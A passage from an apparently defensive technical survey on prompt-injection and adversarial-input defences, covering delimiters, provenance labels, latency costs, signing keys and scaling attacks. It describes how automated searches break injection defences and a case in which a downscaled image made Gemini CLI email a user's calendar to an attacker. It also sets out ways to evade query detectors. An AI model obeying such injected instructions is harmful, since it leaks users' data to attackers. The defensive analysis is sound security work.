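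The test appears to have used delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues advise against. *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's standard implementation, which puts the same fixed symbols around every tool response. The 95% figure therefore may not apply to datamarking or random markers. But the attacks that worked were the same types that worked on undefended models, which suggests that forging the symbols was not essential. Changing the symbols would not have stopped an attack that got the model to carry out the injected task without forging them.

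Training the model to resist injected instructions did not solve the problem either. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the automated search raised it to 96%. The search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter that screens text for attacks.

### Enforcing the distinction

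Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, argue that marks in the text fail because the model can ignore them. In their tests on Llama 3, fixed delimiters lowered attack success from 32.5% to 11.7% on one dataset but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Unpredictable markers raised attack success from 17.2% to 26.6% on a third.

Their alternative builds the source labels into the network. The application labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an untrusted source. The network then adjusts its attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others:

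$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which depends on content. The second depends only on the labels $r_i$ and $r_j$, and starts at a large negative value, $-\delta$, when the model's or user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. Because attention weights are proportional to $e^{a_{ij}}$, a $\delta$ of 5 would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to the others to 0.7% of its previous value. Further training then adjusts these values. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success was near zero on four datasets and that the design withstood white-box adaptive attacks.

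However, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the inserted attack as untrusted in their training examples, and treated the surrounding document as permitted content. A real application can rarely identify which sentence of an email is the attack. If it labels the whole email untrusted, the network suppresses the text it is supposed to summarise. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness on 805 general requests, so their results do not show whether the model can still work with documents labelled untrusted.

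Software outside the model can enforce the distinction between trusted and untrusted data, without relying on the model to follow it. Peh describes CaMeL, a 2025 system that processes the two separately, tracks where data came from and restricts what the application may do with it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes a related design for agents that run continuously. In its design, anything the model writes inherits the labels of every source that contributed to it, so paraphrasing an attacker's instruction does not remove its label. Permissions come through a separate channel that the model cannot write to. The proposal includes no measurements.

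With such a system, an injected instruction might still cause the model to attempt a payment, but the software could block it because the account number came from a stranger's email. The software would also block payment of a genuine invoice unless the user approved it. Restricting actions does not protect the text of an answer, so an injection could still make a summary false.

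## What a preprocessing step demands of a running system

Tests of preprocessing defences usually focus on accuracy under attack, but a deployed system also has to respond by a deadline and handle whatever inputs arrive. These demands differ between a driving camera, a streaming speech recogniser and a public image-moderation service, so a step that suits one may be useless in another.

### Three systems and their time limits

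Vehicle cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for car computers, uses slower rates of 12 and 15 frames a second, which allow 83 and 67 milliseconds per frame. It rates a system by its 99.9th-percentile delay, the time within which the system answers 999 of every 1,000 queries. At 15 frames a second, that leaves about one slower answer a minute.

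A preprocessing step has to fit into the time left by the system's other work. The driving controller in *Beyond Planning* (2026) has 50 milliseconds per cycle, and perception uses about 16 of them. A defence that ran perception on three noisy copies of the input, one after another, would take about 48 milliseconds, nearly the whole cycle.

Preprocessing delay matters in autonomous driving because the car keeps moving while the step runs. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a car at speed $v$ travels $vL$ metres between taking a measurement and acting on it $L$ seconds later. At 100 km/h, the car travels 4 metres in the 0.15 seconds needed for a smoothed prediction from 100 copies, and 476 metres in the 17 seconds DiffPure takes.

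Timing the model alone can hide a missed deadline. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a vehicle test with a limit of 1.2 seconds. The planning model DriveVA met the limit on its own computing time, but every plan was late when timed from the camera's exposure to the finished plan. Another model missed the limit by 4 milliseconds, less than the 6 milliseconds needed to compute a message authentication code for a 3 MB image. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also requires a limit on the age difference between sensor streams. A defence that delays only the camera images could break that limit by making them older than the laser scanner's data.

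Some designs tolerate slower perception. *Beyond Planning* tested a controller that keeps adjusting the steering and speed between perception results. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car drove about equally well at reduced perception rates. When the same network held each command until the next, its performance collapsed at five results a second. A defence that takes a tenth of a second might therefore be acceptable in a car with such a controller.

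A streaming speech recogniser transcribes words while the speaker is still talking. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an attack by Carlini and Wagner in which a recording sounds almost unchanged but the recogniser transcribes text that the attacker chose. Park and colleagues name speech recognition as an application with strict time limits but give no figure. At a minimum, the recogniser must process sound as fast as it arrives. If each second of sound takes 1.1 seconds to process, the transcript of a ten-minute call ends a minute late. If the recogniser needs 20 milliseconds for each 200-millisecond piece of sound, it can process at most ten noisy copies of each piece in sequence without falling behind. It also can't use a defence that needs the whole recording, such as a vote between complete transcripts, until the speaker has finished.

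An image-moderation service checks uploaded pictures against a website's rules. It can often hold a picture for a few seconds, so its main difficulty is volume. Suppose it receives a million images a day, or about 12 a second. The table compares the processing times of earlier defences with the demands of this service and of the driving camera. The times come from different hardware, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

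| Step | Time per image | Frames arriving meanwhile, at 30 a second | Processors for a million images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code, 3 MB image | 0.006 s | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| One-step purifier | 0.1 s | 3 | 1.2 |
| Smoothed prediction, 100 copies | 0.15 s | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Embedding Sun and Yang's watermark | 0.3 s | 9 | 3.5 |
| DiffPure | 17.14 s | 514 | 198 |
| Smoothing certificate, 100,000 copies | 110 s | 3,300 | 1,273 |

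The last column assumes that images arrive evenly through the day. A real service would need spare capacity for busy hours.

### Delay and throughput

Delay is the time a system takes to answer one input, and throughput is the number of inputs it finishes per second. Extra hardware can always increase throughput. With 514 graphics cards running DiffPure, an operator could keep up with a 30-frame-per-second camera by sending each new frame to a free card, but every purified frame would still be 17 seconds old.

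Whether extra hardware also reduces delay depends on how the work divides. If a defence runs a network $n$ times, each run takes $c$ seconds and $p$ processors are available, the delay is

$$\lceil n/p\rceil\,c\ \text{ for a vote over noisy copies}\qquad\text{and}\qquad nc\ \text{ for a chain of denoising steps}$$

The copies in a vote don't depend on each other, so 100 processors can classify 100 copies in about the time of one. Denoising steps have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the image the previous step produced. DiffPure takes 150 steps of about 0.11 seconds each on an ImageNet photograph, and the steps would have to be about 500 times faster to fit into 33 milliseconds. Splitting a step between processors speeds it up somewhat, but by far less than that.

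Even a vote is demanding for a car's processors, because dividing the copies between them does not reduce the total computation. Shojaei and colleagues report that car chips perform between 5 and 1,000 trillion operations a second at peak and use tens to hundreds of watts. A data centre can add processors when it needs them, but a car is limited to the ones on board.

Methods that stop voting once the result is clear reduce the average time, but a driving system must meet its deadline on the slowest frames too. Images with nearly tied votes take the longest, and an attacker can search for them.

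### Images without a mark

Checking a signature takes little time, but the check works only if the image has one. Suppose 2% of the moderation service's million daily images carry a trusted signature. If the service rejects the rest, it turns away 980,000 images a day, nearly all from honest users. If it accepts them, an attacker can avoid the check by uploading an unsigned image.

The service could instead treat a missing mark as a warning sign, but at this coverage it is hardly any evidence. If 100 of the million images are attacks and none of those has a mark, attacks make up 0.0100% of all images and 0.0102% of unmarked ones. In general, if a share $c$ of images is marked and attacks never are, a missing mark multiplies the probability of an attack by

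$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

At 98% coverage the factor would be 50, and the service could examine the 20,000 unmarked images more closely. Human reviewers spending ten seconds on each would need about 56 hours a day. At 2% coverage they would need about 2,722 hours a day, or 340 eight-hour shifts.

This problem disappears when one operator controls every source of images. A factory that inspects its own products, for example, owns both the camera and the computer that receives the images. It can mark every image and reject any without the mark. If it rejects a valid image by mistake, it only has to photograph the part again.

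A draft outline of security controls from NIST (2026) contrasts two similar settings. In one, a company predicts equipment failures from its own sensor data. In the other, it screens résumés submitted by the public. One proposed control restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company can apply this control in full to the maintenance system, but the recruitment system has to accept résumés from strangers, so there the company can only restrict the format.

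A system is not closed just because the operator wrote its software. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a 2018 fraud against a Chinese face-recognition system used for tax. Two fraudsters used a modified phone to bypass the camera and pass synthetic faces directly to the app. If the app had marked each image on arrival, it would have marked the fakes as genuine. A speech recogniser on a customer's phone has the same weakness if the customer can replace the microphone's signal.

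### Issuing and withdrawing keys

To mark every image, an operator has to put a key in every camera. If 10,000 cameras share one key, a thief who extracts it from any of them can forge images that appear to come from any of the others. Separate keys limit the damage to one camera, but the receiver then has to know which camera sent each image.

A receiver that checks message authentication codes or a watermark like Sun and Yang's needs as much protection as the cameras, because an intruder could use the secrets it holds to forge marks for every camera. With digital signatures, an intruder would find only public keys, but could still add a false key to the receiver's list.

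The operator also has to be able to withdraw a stolen key. A vehicle without a network connection may rely on an outdated list of withdrawn keys for days. Replacing all keys daily would limit the use of a stolen key to about a day, unless the thief can obtain the new one the same way. During each change, the receiver has to accept the old key briefly because some images are still in transit. Withdrawing a key also casts doubt on genuine images that already carry its mark, as Nikon's customers found, unless a trusted timestamp shows that they predate the theft.

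Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. A factory can take another photograph, but a car at 100 km/h can't simply ignore its camera because a key has expired. The controls proposed in NIST's outline include fail-safe procedures, which for a car could mean slowing down and relying on other sensors. The outline also suggests giving each program that trains, runs or monitors a model its own identity and only the access it needs, which would limit how many programs could leak a key.

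### Random answers and repeated attempts

A defence that draws new randomness for each input lets an attacker submit the same image until one draw fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
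| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A defence that works 99% of the time gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The attacker needs no gradients or scores, only a way to tell whether an image got through.

An attacker can resubmit the same image until the random noise produces an error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They propose fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its noise, so that every prediction uses the same noise. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly on 90% of draws. Its chance of being right ten times in a row is 35% if it draws fresh noise each time and 90% if it reuses the first draw. Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed versions of randomised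 smoothing on CIFAR-10. Repeated attempts lowered the accuracy of the random version, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image, but had no effect on the fixed version.

Lucas and colleagues also tested white-box attacks, since fixing the noise could make these easier. Smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once the vote included around five copies. Under one of AutoAttack's attacks, DiffPure's accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. But the 21-point loss with one fixed pattern is substantial, and later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy so far below 88% that this comparison may not hold against them.

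Fixed noise also lets attackers share any image that gets through once, because that image will get through every time. Deriving the noise from each image and a secret key would not prevent repeated attempts either, since changing one pixel produces new noise.

Randomness also complicates audits and appeals. If a borderline photograph passes moderation on 90% of draws, two people who upload it will receive different decisions 18% of the time. If one of them appeals and the photograph passes on a second run, the reviewer can't tell whether the first decision came from a fault or an unlucky draw. Storing the seed and model version with every decision solves this, because the operator can then repeat the calculation exactly. At 16 bytes per seed, a million decisions a day add 16 MB of seeds daily. The operator must still keep future seeds secret. NIST's outline proposes controls for event logging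 and traceability, which such records would support. It also proposes a control for predictable behaviour in input checks, which is harder to demonstrate for a step that is random by design.

### Attacks on the preprocessing itself

Many image models accept only certain sizes, so the software around them shrinks larger pictures first. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes how an attacker can exploit this step. The attacker adds a small change $\Delta$ to a source image $S$ so that

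$$A=S+\Delta,\qquad A\ \text{looks like}\ S,\qquad \text{shrink}(A)\approx T$$

where $T$ is a different picture. A person who opens the file sees $S$, but the model receives $T$.

This is possible because many scaling methods do not use all pixels equally, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each area and ignores the rest. When it shrinks an image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100, 1% of the original pixels determine the result. Area scaling averages all 100 pixels in each block, so an attacker would have to change the block's average colour, which people are more likely to notice.

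The attack doesn't depend on the model, so it would succeed even against one that resisted every adversarial example. The model correctly classifies the picture it receives, but the user saw a different one. Xie's random resizing would come too late to help, because other software has usually shrunk the image before this step enlarges it.

Researchers have disagreed about how serious downscaling attacks are. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) suggested limiting the size of inputs, checking for large changes after scaling, or using safer methods such as bicubic scaling, which combines 16 neighbouring pixels. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) judged the attacks easy to detect and defeat, and found that only some popular machine-learning software was vulnerable by default.

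Major products still had this weakness in August 2025. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk. One such picture made Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The assistant had permission to act through a connected service without asking the user, and it showed no preview of the shrunk image. The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's web interface and Genspark, another company's AI agent. Trail of Bits' tool can attack bicubic scaling, so the 2017 advice to rely on that method no longer holds.

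Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user the version that the model receives. The company considers the strongest defence to be a system design that prevents text inside an image from triggering a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

Preprocessing can also activate a small perturbation that was harmless before. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two perturbations in one image. A coarse pattern misleads the classifier, while a fine pattern hides the coarse one's effect. Shrinking or JPEG compression removes much of the fine pattern and leaves the coarse one. Against robust models, the fine pattern hid the effect in more than 84% of images before preprocessing, and the attack fooled the models 96.3% of the time afterwards. A detector that examines the uploaded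 file can therefore approve an image that becomes adversarial after preprocessing.

The remedy is to run the check on exactly the pixels the model will receive. The operator also has to repeat security tests when the preprocessing changes. NIST's outline warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it extends impact analysis to the data pipeline. That analysis would cover an update to the library that resizes images.

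### What operators can use instead

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers judge defences too narrowly, by asking whether an isolated model can withstand unlimited attacks. A real system can detect an attack in progress and respond. The Square attack needed an average of 63 queries per success against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 72 against an adversarially trained one. Most of these queries were slight variations of the same image.

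In tests, the detector Blacklight compared a fingerprint of each query with those of the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. With the adversarially trained classifier, it caught the Square attacker in 87 of 100 trials, after 22 queries on average. The attacker could avoid detection by submitting enough unrelated images between attack queries to push the earlier ones out of Blacklight's memory. A longer memory would force the attacker to submit more of them. If a service receives a million images a day and each fingerprint takes one kilobyte, storing a day's fingerprints needs only a gigabyte.

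An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts, so the detector has to compare images from all users. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms among 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands. But these were research collections, and a public service would also receive thousands of recompressed copies of the same popular picture, which it would have to distinguish from an attacker's variations.

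Rate limits slow an attack. With 100 queries per account per day, an attack of 1,000 queries takes one account ten days, or ten accounts one day. The campaign to copy Claude used about 24,000 accounts, which could send 2.4 million queries a day under this limit. Blocking accounts after failed attempts is more effective against repeated submission. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the service closes an account after three rejections, each account has about a 3% chance of succeeding, so the attacker needs about 34 accounts per success. The defence therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open an account. The service also has to avoid closing the accounts of honest users whom the check wrongly rejects.

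Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures detects an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model. In its 2025 guidance, NIST warns that motivated, well-resourced attackers trying to copy a model can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. NIST also lists three types of defence against adversarial examples that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. The list does not include input watermarks or random transformations without a certificate.

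NIST's more practical guidance is still a draft. Its January 2026 outline for this type of system proposes automated monitoring for attempts to mislead a model, with alerts to staff, and treats unusual activity as a reason to start an incident response. In October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered that outline. NIST had renamed the project that month to comply with an executive order on terminology. It plans to finish the series in 2027.

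Evidence from real systems suggests that many attackers use simpler methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing-website detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients. At ID.me, a US identity-checking service, people made more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face check in the second half of 2020, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Such changes are far larger than the perturbation budgets in most tests of randomised defences, so little can be learned from those tests about how the defences would handle them.

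However, the phishing study cannot show that optimised attacks are rare, because it covered only cases the model had marked as uncertain. An attack that made the model confidently wrong would not have reached the analysts. To estimate how often this happens, an operator would also have to send a random sample of confident decisions to human reviewers. If one confident decision in 10,000 resulted from such an attack, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three.
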